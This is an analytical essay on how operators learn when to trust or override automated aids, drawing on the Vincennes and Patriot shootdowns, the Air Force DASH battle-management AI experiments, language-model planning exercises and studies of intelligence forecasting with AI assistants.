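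Tests of Aegis itself were more obviously scripted. *Machine Failing* describes an investigation by the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress. Threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that one was due when other aircraft left, so they knew roughly where, when and what type of attack to expect. This is Case E, because the script helped crews to be right, as mentors helped the new hires in Hogarth's example. The auditors held their interviews before the disaster, so hindsight did not shape what they heard.

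In the Gulf, intelligence reports told crews what to expect, as a script does in a drill. The reports warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend and said that F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas. Crist quoted an expert opinion that the false reports of a descent might be explained by "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening may reject or misread data that don't fit. A crew used to tests in which the expected attack always comes would be more prone to this. Such habits could plausibly have contributed, but nobody has shown that they did. According to *Machine Failing*, later studies put more weight on information overload and awkward displays.

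### How much training explains

Poor display design is a strong rival explanation for the Vincennes shootdown. Aegis gave altitude as a number, without showing whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in the middle of a battle. The large screens could not show live altitude. *Machine Failing* reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had pushed for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s after serving on ships with similar systems in Vietnam. The Navy commented on the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

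Another software problem could reverse the interpretation of this case. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then automatically switched it to 4131, the number the Sides was using. Meanwhile, 4474 became the number of an American naval aircraft more than 100 miles away. By one account, that aircraft was landing, and crew members who looked up 4474 got its falling altitude. If so, they trusted correct data about the wrong aircraft, which is closer to automation bias.

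The ship's log shows that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch. Another recalled the altitude starting to fall when the airliner was 20 to 25 miles away, which was at about the same time. The mix-up could therefore have first led the crew to believe the airliner was descending. But it is a poor explanation for the reports of descent in the last half-minute, because Aegis seems to have dropped 4474 by then.

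The rules of engagement also limited what a better-trained crew could have achieved. Under local instructions, ships had to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that a correct altitude was unlikely to have changed the decision, but Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view gets some support from the fact that Rogers was still weighing evidence. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals.

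In the Tornado case, the British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and crew training was only part of one. A working IFF would have prevented the shootdown. *Machine Failing* blames the way the Army bought the Patriot, because operators tested it only when its basic design could no longer be changed. This is a good argument about who was responsible, but it doesn't excuse the training, because if the Army could not fix a known flaw in the software, it had more reason to teach crews about it.

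Training is therefore substantially to blame for the loss of the Tornado. The Army knew from exercises and tests that the system made such mistakes, and a crew that had learned to expect them might have waited. Training is less to blame for the loss of the F-18, where a false track and a new procedure combined in a way few people would have foreseen, though a director with more practice in automatic mode might have given a different order. The case for blaming training is weakest for the Vincennes, where more drills of the same kind would probably have made little difference.

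### What changed afterwards

After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get authorisation, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. It was an overcorrection, because the Patriot had been very good at stopping missiles. Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop, so nobody saw what harm the restriction could have done. Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

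The Navy responded to the Vincennes disaster mainly through technology and research. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans to modify the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests. Crowe also wanted senior officers to confirm important reports, such as a change in altitude, before the captain acted on them. Kahneman and Klein write that the disaster led the Navy to start a research programme on tactical decisions under stress.

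There is indirect evidence that the Navy did not apply the lesson about displays to its other systems. In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with a tanker, and ten sailors died. Investigators found problems with the destroyer's navigation software, and the Navy said in its review that designers tended to add automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

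The Army accepted that the Patriot is not always right, and added more oversight of decisions to fire. Its training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found in 2017 that courses were not much longer, that most changes were additions to the old curriculum, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. His assessment rests largely on his own observations over decades. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

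## Planning exercises with AI-generated courses of action

An investigation can usually establish whether an aircraft on a radar screen was friendly or hostile, but it is much harder to establish whether a staff was right to accept a plan. Since 2025, the US Air Force has been testing AI aids that propose plans, and Army and Marine officers have planned with language models at their staff colleges and at a combat training centre. These officers learned a lot about how fast the aids are, but none of the published accounts describes anyone telling them which of their decisions to accept or override the aids were right.

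### The DASH experiments

The Air Force calls its series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each round lasts about two weeks and takes place in Las Vegas. Software teams build AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle, and the battle managers then use the tools in simulated fighting. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each of the first three rounds covered one kind of decision.

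In April 2025, American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario by conventional means and then a similar one with AI, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making*. In the July round, developers watched crews work without AI, built tools for them and then compared crews with and without the tools, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Henley's official account of the September round, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, lists American, Canadian and British operators and seven software teams, six from companies and one from the Air Force squadron that hosted the event.

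Air Force officers gave these results.

| | Task for the software | Speed | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which objects call for action | About seven times as fast with AI | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes | Errors on par with people's; one tool about 70% valid |
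| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |

The gain in speed is too large to doubt, but the quality comparisons are weaker. In DASH 1, the staff used the AI on their second scenario, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The DASH 3 figures compare 97 percent for the best tool with 48 percent for people in general. Comparing the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, would probably show a smaller gap.

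Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had converted all the briefing documents and spreadsheets into a format its software could read. Ohlund did not think any of the tools were ready for operational use.

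### What counted as a viable plan

Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense identifies who judged the plans in DASH 3 or what criteria they used. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the series, told reporters that some of the AI's plans in DASH 2 would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a tool that picks an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Such a plan fails for physical reasons, whether or not attacking the target is wise. If the judges in DASH 3 applied similar tests, a plan counted as viable if a force could carry it out, which is a much lower standard than being a good plan.

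The simulation in DASH 3 could not fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. A score of 97 percent is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making mistakes like the one Claude described.

These scores also affect when it makes sense to override the aid, because a planner who rejects its plan has to replace it. Suppose the planner's own plans are viable 48 percent of the time and the aid's 97 percent. Overriding then helps only if a warning sign lowers the chance that the aid's plan is viable to below 48 percent. Because only 3 in 100 of the aid's plans are bad, the sign would have to be about 35 times as common among bad plans as among viable ones. Cloud over the target might be a strong enough sign if the plan uses an infrared weapon, but a vague sense that something is off probably isn't.

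A planner who can repair the aid's plan instead of replacing it needs much less evidence. Some operators seem to have worked this way. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation.

### What the operators found out

Feedback in DASH went mainly from the operators to the developers. During the 45-minute simulations of DASH 2, industry teams often sat beside the battle managers and used the managers' comments to improve the software, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger event, MASH, that linked tools for all three tasks. Henley writes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that operators there acted as "expert evaluators", looking for limitations in the AI's logic while the developers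 sat directly behind them.

Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that in the July 2026 round, a program assessed each trial in real time and showed vendors and operators "process execution metrics". A crew can learn from such metrics that it finished sooner with the aid, but not whether it was right to accept or reject a particular plan.

DASH is meant to test software, and this is not a flaw in such a test. But people form opinions of an aid even when no one means to train them. Henley writes that trust in the AI rose steadily during DASH 3, and Nguyen explained that its useful first drafts had increased hers. She had good evidence that the tool saved time, but she could judge its plans only as well as her own skill allowed, and the organisers had designed the scenario to exceed that skill.

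Linking tools makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Each simulation in MASH combined three tools from different teams, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. One tool identified what needed attention, the next matched capabilities to it and the third built courses of action. If each tool is right 95 percent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them along the way, about 14 percent of the final plans contain at least one error. If the Air Force automated all 13 battle management decisions with tools that were right 97 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 33 percent. A battle manager who sees only the final plan would struggle to tell which tool made an error, just as players of the naval game with two advisers could not tell which adviser was losing them points.

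### Officers planning with a language model

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) reports that 14 students at the US Army Command and General Staff College analysed a mission in the traditional way while two others did it with AI agents they had built. The larger group took about five hours and the pair took about two, including about an hour setting up the agents. The AI briefing was 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent excluding the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw.

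On this scale, 100 percent meant an exact match with the human staff's product. The human briefing therefore served as the correct answer, although nobody had established that it was correct. Weist and Kepley thought the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students', but an aid could not earn a higher score by improving on the staff's work. An officer could learn from these scores only how often the aid's output matches a staff's.

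The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model during four planning exercises in 2024–25 and tracked the results through surveys and usage records. Chapa and Cantu (2025) write in *Human-Machine Planning* that the college never measured success by whether the plans were flawless. Students used the model most in the early analysis of the mission and less when developing and comparing courses of action. The few who kept using it reported better answers, but they rated the answers themselves.

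Students were also more eager to use the model outside their own specialities. An artillery officer told Chapa and Cantu that he used it more readily when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. This is sensible, since he had more to gain there, but it means that people use the aid most where they are least able to notice its mistakes, and so most need someone to tell them the correct answer.

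Officers of a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI under more realistic conditions, at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Three of them, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, describe the exercise in an article for the Modern War Institute. The staff produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. For one order, a plans officer explained the defence aloud for 20 minutes, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft. But the staff deliberately did not use AI to develop courses of action, which they considered a matter for human judgment.

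Their section chiefs caught several errors in the AI's drafts, including wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate movement), control measures that did not exist in the original order, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. This was the closest any of these exercises came to giving officers feedback on individual outputs, and the officers produced it themselves by checking the drafts against the order and the map. They credit training and discipline for catching the errors, but the share they caught is unknown because an error that everyone missed would not be on their list.

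### Why a plan has no ground truth

The brigade could check a unit's name because the correct name existed before the AI wrote anything, but no such answer exists for the choice between attacking from the north and attacking from the south. The exercise plays only the course of action the commander chooses, so nobody sees what the others would have achieved, including the AI's plan if the staff overrode it.

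The plan played in an exercise produces only one result, which depends partly on luck. Suppose the AI's plan would win 60 percent of the time and the staff's own plan 50 percent. The staff would have to play each plan about 300 times to show reliably that the AI's is better. (This assumes a test with a 5 percent chance of wrongly favoring the AI's plan when the two are equal, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the real difference.) Only a simulation can run that many battles, and its results are only as good as its model of the enemy.

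Exercises therefore rely on raters or umpires. Players often dispute umpires' rulings, and a crew that thinks a ruling was wrong may learn nothing from it. Even good raters can mislead a crew when the aid is rarely wrong. Suppose 50 of an aid's 1,000 plans are bad, and raters misjudge one plan in ten. They will mark 45 of the bad plans as bad, but also 95 of the 950 good ones. Of the 140 plans marked bad, 68 percent will actually be good, so a crew looking for a pattern in the aid's mistakes would mostly be looking at the raters' mistakes.

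A detailed rubric can make raters more consistent. *MA-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models plan military operations. Each model gets ten to twelve documents like those a real staff would receive. A second language model then grades its work with an expert-written rubric, using US joint planning doctrine as the standard. According to *MA-Bench*, the value of a staff product lies in its "defensibility". An exercise could use such a rubric to grade officers' plans within minutes. Officers would learn to recognise plans that experts consider sound, which is useful, but a plan can follow doctrine fully and still fail against an enemy who knows that doctrine.

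A plan also contains many smaller claims, and some of them do have right answers.

| Part of the plan | Example | What can settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts from the order | Unit names, boundaries, timings | The order itself, at once |
| Feasibility | The weapon can find its target through cloud | Calculation or technical data, usually at once |
| Forecasts | The enemy will move its reserve within six hours | Events in the exercise, if the plan's conditions are met |
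| Choice of plan | Attack from the north, not the south | Raters' judgment |

Exercises could give good feedback on the first two parts, which include nearly all the AI errors that officers have described from DASH 2 and the brigade's exercise. They could sometimes give good feedback on forecasts too. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026) describes a practical exercise in which students had to choose the enemy's most likely course of action from five, and one group without an intelligence officer used AI to help. Instructors who decide in advance which course the enemy will follow can tell the students afterwards whether the AI identified it, but a real enemy might choose differently from the instructors.

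### Pfaff's alternative to reliability

Some military thinkers conclude that accuracy is the wrong measure for plans. Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that reliability measures work well when AI classifies a vehicle or describes current conditions, because someone can in principle check the answer. They help least when the output concerns the future, because a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have no right answer.

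For mysteries, Pfaff proposes asking how well the people and the software together fit their environment. Representational fit is whether they detect the relevant information and present it accurately and intelligibly. Inferential fit is whether their explanations are plausible, coherent, suited to the context and able to guide action. Output and adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions and whether feedback improves the next round. Commanders and staffs would assess fit in every planning cycle and watch for signs that their understanding was drifting from reality.

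Checking for representational fit would have helped in DASH 2. A staff that asked whether the aid's picture included everything relevant could have noticed that it left out the clouds. But that question has a right answer, so an ordinary accuracy test would also have caught the problem.

Inferential fit is a less convincing guide to when to trust a language model, because such models produce plausible, coherent prose more easily than anything else. The brigade's officers called their most dangerous problem "hidden confidence", meaning text that was polished but wrong. People can also build a coherent story without AI. The Vincennes crew's story of a diving fighter was plausible, suited the context and guided action, but it was wrong.

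Adaptive fit depends on feedback, so the problem it was meant to solve remains. Pfaff compares trust in an aid to an animal's trust in its senses and notes that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. But a predator learns in a kind environment, where it hunts often and finds out within minutes whether it has caught anything. A staff does not have that advantage, and has little to adapt to if it plans three operations in an exercise and hears raters' opinions of them.

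Pfaff also draws the line between present and future too sharply. Although nobody can verify a single probability, a long series of them can be checked against outcomes, as with weather forecasters' chances of rain. The same method works for the forecasts inside plans if someone records enough of them as probabilities. Pfaff's argument is strongest for the choice between whole plans, because even a long series of results would not show how the rejected plans would have done.

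The commentary contains no scale for scoring fit and no experiment. An exercise could serve as the experiment by having two staffs separately rate the fit of the same aids. If their ratings disagreed, or did not predict which aids' forecasts came true, fit would be little more than an impression.

Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. But by the figures from DASH, a crew that accepts every plan without checking from an aid that is 97 percent right lets through 3 bad plans in 100. With an aid that is 70 percent right, the crew would have to catch 27 of 30 bad plans to do equally well, and few crews are that alert. Zerilli's argument holds if the rare errors are much more harmful than the common ones, or if the crew can no longer plan for itself when the aid stops working.

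### How many decisions a crew would need

Even with perfect verdicts, a crew needs enough cases to learn when to rely on an aid. If an aid is wrong 5 percent of the time and a crew makes 40 decisions with it during an exercise, the chance that the crew encounters no errors is 0.95 to the 40th power, or about 13 percent.

Finding out whether the error rate is 5 percent or 10 percent, a difference that could decide how much checking is worthwhile, takes about 150 scored decisions. The standard formula, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the higher rate, is

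n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 149.

In 150 decisions, the better aid will make 7 or 8 errors on average and the worse one 15. With many fewer decisions, chance can easily hide the difference. If the raters misjudge one plan in ten, the apparent error rates rise from 5 and 10 percent to 14 and 18 percent, and the crew needs about 500 decisions to tell the aids apart.

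These numbers apply to a single overall rate. A crew that wants to know whether the aid is worse at rerouting aircraft than at planning strikes needs about 150 scored decisions for each. With four kinds of situation, the total is about 600. If one kind makes up a tenth of the cases, the crew would need about 1,500 decisions to collect 150 of that kind.

DASH is quite close to supplying these numbers. The software teams in DASH 2 worked on about 20 problems in an hour, so a crew that made one decision per problem would reach 150 decisions in seven or eight hours. Ordinary staff exercises supply far fewer cases. At three operations orders per visit, the brigade in Louisiana would need 50 visits to a training centre. Officers change jobs long before that, so a staff can learn about an aid's whole plans only from other staffs' records, if at all. A staff can get many more cases by scoring the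 parts of each plan. One order contains dozens of unit names, timings and distances, and officers can check each one to learn how often the aid gets that kind of detail wrong.

The number of options an aid produces is a poor measure of how much people can learn from it. Two of the tools in DASH 2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is more than anyone could have read. The tools ranked their options, so users mainly need to know how often the top ones are wrong, and they can't tell that from an overall validity of 70 percent. Options for the same problem also tend to share the same mistake. If an aid overlooks the clouds and proposes 50 plans with infrared weapons, users learn about only one mistake.

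### New versions of the software

All these counts assume that the aid stays the same while people learn about it. In DASH it changed constantly, because the purpose of the exercise was to improve it. An Air Force researcher who led MASH said the developers made changes rapidly, and that the volume and quality of the plans rose remarkably in the second week. The changes were good for the software, but whatever operators had learned in the first week about where it failed was partly out of date by the second.

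Ohlund reported that correcting a single algorithm would have raised the validity of one tool in DASH 2 from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. That one fault therefore caused at least about two thirds of the tool's bad recommendations. If the fault left visible signs, an operator could have learned it quickly, as players learned the planted faults in the computer game. But a fault that causes so many errors is also the first one a developer will fix. The errors that users can learn most easily are thus likely to disappear soonest, leaving a better aid whose mistakes are harder to predict.

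An update can improve an aid but make a crew's results worse. Suppose a crew has learned that its aid makes mistakes in bad weather, so it checks every bad-weather recommendation, catches all the errors and accepts every other recommendation. The developer then fixes the weather problem but introduces a few mistakes in other conditions, which the crew accepts.

| Errors in 1,000 recommendations | Old version | New version |
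| --- | --- | --- |
| In bad weather (100 recommendations) | 40 | 2 |
| In other weather (900 recommendations) | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 50 | 30 |
| Errors that the crew accepts | 10 | 28 |

The aid's error rate falls from 5 to 3 percent, but the crew accepts nearly three times as many errors. The crew keeps checking in bad weather, where checking is now a waste of time. By the same formula, it would need about 250 scored decisions in other weather to notice that the error rate there has risen from about 1 to 3 percent, and it would have to start again if another update arrived first.

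An update that removes some errors but not others produces Case D in Hogarth's terms, in which people keep expecting failures they will no longer meet. An update that moves the errors to new circumstances is closer to Case F, because the cue the crew learned no longer predicts the aid's mistakes. Both cases are wicked, and the crew may not know that anything has changed. The common interface in MASH looked the same to operators whichever company's software was running behind it. This made the tools easier to use, but it also removed the one cue that would have let operators keep a separate record for each tool. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that if a better version of the software becomes available, the Air Force "should be able to replace it".

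Some of what officers learn in an exercise still applies after the AI is updated. An officer who has learned to check that a weapon suits the weather, or that every unit in a draft order exists, can do so with any version, because these checks depend on knowledge of weapons and orders. But knowledge of when checking is unnecessary, which saves time, becomes outdated. The Air Force could renew it by running each new version on the problems from earlier rounds, scoring the parts of the plans that have right answers, and telling crews where the new version makes errors. This would take hours of computing instead of another exercise, but it would work only for problems whose answers someone had kept.

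## Intelligence analysis: judgments whose outcomes come late or unclear

Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that the CIA has used AI to produce an intelligence report without human involvement, and that its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. According to *CIA moves to embed AI across intelligence workflows*, these aids will draft assessments and look for patterns, while human officers keep the final judgment. Analysts will therefore have to accept or override an aid's assessment of what foreign governments and armies are about to do, and they will seldom find out whether they chose well. Yet some analysts have forecast accurately for years with little feedback, so it isn't obvious how much the lack of feedback matters.

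### How the answer gets lost

Suppose an aid estimates a 10 percent chance that a country will start a war within six months, and the analyst overrides it with 30 percent. For six months, nobody can tell whose estimate was closer. If no war comes, the analyst still learns very little, because both estimates made peace likely (90 and 70 percent), so the outcome favours the aid by only 9 to 7. It would take 20 to 25 such disagreements to find out whose estimates were better, by the formula used earlier for error rates.

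Vague wording can make a forecast impossible to score even after the event. In one Canadian intelligence forecast, distrust between a country and a group was almost certain to keep their partnership from becoming a stronger alliance. If the two had then shared intelligence but signed no agreement, the forecaster and a critic could both have claimed to be right. Statements of probability can be just as vague. Before the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961, American military planners thought the chance of success was about 30 percent, but the Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean good odds, and the phrase was too vague to score after the landing failed.

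A warning can also lead people to prevent the event it predicts. In the spring of 1973, Egypt appeared to be preparing an attack on Israel. Israeli military intelligence thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff mobilised some reserves anyway, and no attack came. The intelligence officers looked right, although the mobilisation may have helped to deter Egypt. They again judged war unlikely that October, but Egypt and Syria attacked before Israel had called up most of its reserves.

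Self-defeating warnings can badly distort an aid's record. Suppose an aid warns of an attack 40 times, an attack would follow 20 of the warnings if nobody did anything, and reinforcing the border prevents 80 percent of attacks. A staff that reinforces the border after every warning sees 4 attacks and concludes that the aid is right 10 percent of the time. A staff that ignores every warning sees 20 attacks and concludes that the aid is right 50 percent of the time. The staff that responds sensibly will gradually learn to distrust a useful aid, because its response makes correct warnings look false. The typhoid doctor's actions had the opposite effect, making his own predictions come true.

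Such a staff can still check the facts behind a warning. If the aid reported that the enemy had moved fuel and bridging equipment to the border, later photographs may show whether the report was right, even if the attack never came. But this tests only the aid's reading of the evidence, not its forecast of what the enemy would do.

Sometimes the answer exists but doesn't reach the person who made the judgment. An analyst might reject an aid's claim that a ministry is secretly buying missile parts. If an informant confirms the purchase a year later, the analyst may not have clearance to read the informant's reports. Job rotation can have the same effect. An officer who accepts an aid's three-year forecast about a succession struggle but changes desks after two years will probably be following another region when the ruler dies.

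In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) could score the accuracy of only 40 percent of the 3,881 judgments they collected from a Canadian government unit's reports. About a quarter of the judgments explained past or current events, and another 15 percent were conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Of the remaining 2,315, which were plain forecasts, 372 used words such as "could" or "might" that were too imprecise to turn into a number, and another 381 had outcomes that experts could not settle clearly. That left 1,562 forecasts with both a probability and a clear outcome. Even these were scored only because researchers went back and checked what had happened, which intelligence organisations do not routinely do.

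### Photographs and long-range forecasts

Shanteau's lists place photo interpreters among the experts who perform well and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. An interpreter who identifies a vehicle in a satellite image is judging something that already exists, so a sharper image or a person on the ground can confirm the answer. Trainers can also use images whose contents they know.

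In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) trained 32 US intelligence analysts to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Each analyst judged 40 images, took a 30-minute class on the typical faults of generated images, and then judged 40 more. Some analysts started with one set of images and the rest with the other. The paper reports that the training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, from 72 percent, mainly because analysts became better at recognising real photographs.

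That figure seems to come from a misreading of the statistics. It measures how much more one group improved than the other, which depends largely on which set of images was harder. The published coefficients show that accuracy rose after training from 72 to 78 percent on one set and from 68 to 73 percent on the other, a gain of 5 or 6 points. By the same method, the gain was about 8 points for generated images and 3 for real ones, the reverse of the paper's conclusion. The analysts did get better at telling the two apart (p = 0.003), which is a good result for half an hour of training. A unit could similarly train people on an image-recognition aid by showing them its labels on images whose contents the trainers know.

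Long-range political forecasting is at the other extreme. Kahneman and Klein treat it as close to a zero-validity environment, where the available cues are almost useless for predicting what will happen. They ask readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. History would surely have been very different, but no one could have said how.

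In a zero-validity environment, an analyst can't learn when to override the aid, and the aid can't forecast well either. The sensible response is to distrust any confident long-range forecast, whether from a person or a machine. Where cues are weak but not useless, the aid may have an advantage because algorithms apply such cues more consistently than people do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which statistical methods beat human judgment in 63 and lost in 8. But building such an algorithm requires many similar past cases, which analysts of coups or nuclear crises rarely have.

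### Accurate forecasts with little feedback

The Canadian forecasts came from 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. For internal use, the analysts gave each forecast a probability from 0/10 to 10/10. After excluding some forecasts, Mandel and Barnes scored the remaining 1,514.

| Measure | Result | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts on the correct side of 50 percent | 94% | |
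| Chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't (area under the ROC curve) | 0.94 | 0.5 for guessing |
| Brier score | 0.074 | 0.25 for always saying 50 percent |
| Variation in outcomes explained by the forecasts | 76% | About 20% for the best experts in Tetlock's study |
| Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | 12.7 points | 0 for perfect calibration |

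The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Including the forecasts that Mandel and Barnes left out makes little difference. Giving partial scores to those with unclear outcomes raises the Brier score to 0.090, and counting the vaguely worded ones as 50 percent raises it to 0.097.

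A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found very good calibration. It found no support for the view that the analysts did well because they mostly forecast things that were easy to predict, such as two countries not going to war within six months. Forecasts in the reports' key judgments, for example, were as good as the rest. Mandel and Barnes think that accountability helped, because analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. The time frame probably helped too, since the forecasts looked ahead about a year at most. The results therefore don't contradict Kahneman and Klein on long-range forecasts.

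The analysts' one persistent fault was underconfidence. When they said 75 percent, something closer to 90 percent would have been right. Replacing each probability with a more extreme one from the same scale cut the typical gap from 12.7 points to 4.6, though Mandel and Barnes chose the replacements using the same forecasts, which overstates the improvement. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't, but they were just as underconfident. One would expect this if experience taught them about their region but nobody showed them their scores.

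General warnings are a poor substitute for scores. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* points out that training for analysts stresses the danger of overconfidence and almost ignores underconfidence. Such training may make analysts who are already too cautious even more cautious. Training that dwells on automation bias could likewise lead people who already rely too little on AI aids to rely on them even less.

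### Forecasting tournaments

Organisers of forecasting tournaments create the feedback that ordinary analysis lacks. They write questions with a deadline and a definite answer, collect probabilities, and score them when the answer is known. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years, an average of almost two results a week. Skill was surprisingly consistent over time, so the best scores were not just luck.

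Some participants also received short training in probability. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that it encouraged them to start from how often similar events had happened before and to average multiple estimates. The training improved both their calibration and their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) analysed four years of these tournaments and found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent, which would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. Forecasters were overconfident by about 3 percentage points overall, and training and teamwork together reduced this to 1.

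These gains reflect teaching more than feedback, since untrained participants also received scores. The advice to average is also useful with AI aids. An analyst who says 70 percent when the aid says 90 could settle on 80 without knowing which is more reliable. The Brier score of the average is never worse than the mean of the two scores. But it can be worse than the better score, so someone who knows which forecaster to trust may do better by following that one.

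### Working with a language model

Deborah Pfaff (2026) of the National Intelligence University warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. Experiments so far have had mixed results.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people answer six forecasting questions in November 2023, more than five weeks before anyone could know the answers. One group used an AI assistant prompted to forecast carefully, another used one prompted to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen, and a control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Errors were 24 percent smaller than the control group's with the careful assistant and 28 percent smaller with the overconfident one, but the difference between the two assistants could easily be chance.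 In an analysis that excluded one unusual question, errors were 41 percent smaller with the careful assistant and 29 percent smaller with the overconfident one.

Participants do not seem to have accepted everything the biased assistant told them. When the researchers asked it directly how many migrants would reach Europe by sea that December, its answer was almost six times too high, yet its users' average error on that question was about the same as the control group's. They may have recognised that the number was absurd, though the researchers also trimmed extreme errors, which would hide some of the damage. The careful assistant's users had about half the error, so the others were still worse off for having the biased one, and no participant had any results from which to learn this.

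*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) used prediction-market questions that closed between November 2025 and January 2026. The table gives average Brier scores multiplied by 100.

| Forecasters | Number | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
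| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone, average of four | | 5.5 |

Those who used the model to check a guess did worse than someone who answered 50 percent every time, which would score 25. Ming's notes suggest that they used it to reinforce their own reasoning rather than to challenge it. If this holds up, telling analysts to "check with the AI" could be harmful.

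But this is a small pilot, and the planned replication matters more than these numbers. Ming sorted people into the three styles afterwards, so the styles may not have caused the differences. The people who supposedly adopted the model's answers can't simply have copied them, because they scored 10.4 and even the weakest model scored 7.1 alone. Scores within some groups are also oddly uniform. For example, the 35 people without AI had a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points, but averages over ten questions would normally vary several times as much.

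Only one of these studies used soldiers and a realistic intelligence task. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 29 German soldiers half an hour to analyse 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. The 14 with an AI tool averaged 18.2 points and the 15 without it averaged 11.5. The tool helped mainly with short factual questions. Its users' probability estimates were also closer to those of seven experienced analysts who had read the same articles. The study treated the analysts' judgments as correct, so an aid that led soldiers to share the analysts' mistakes would also have improved their scores.

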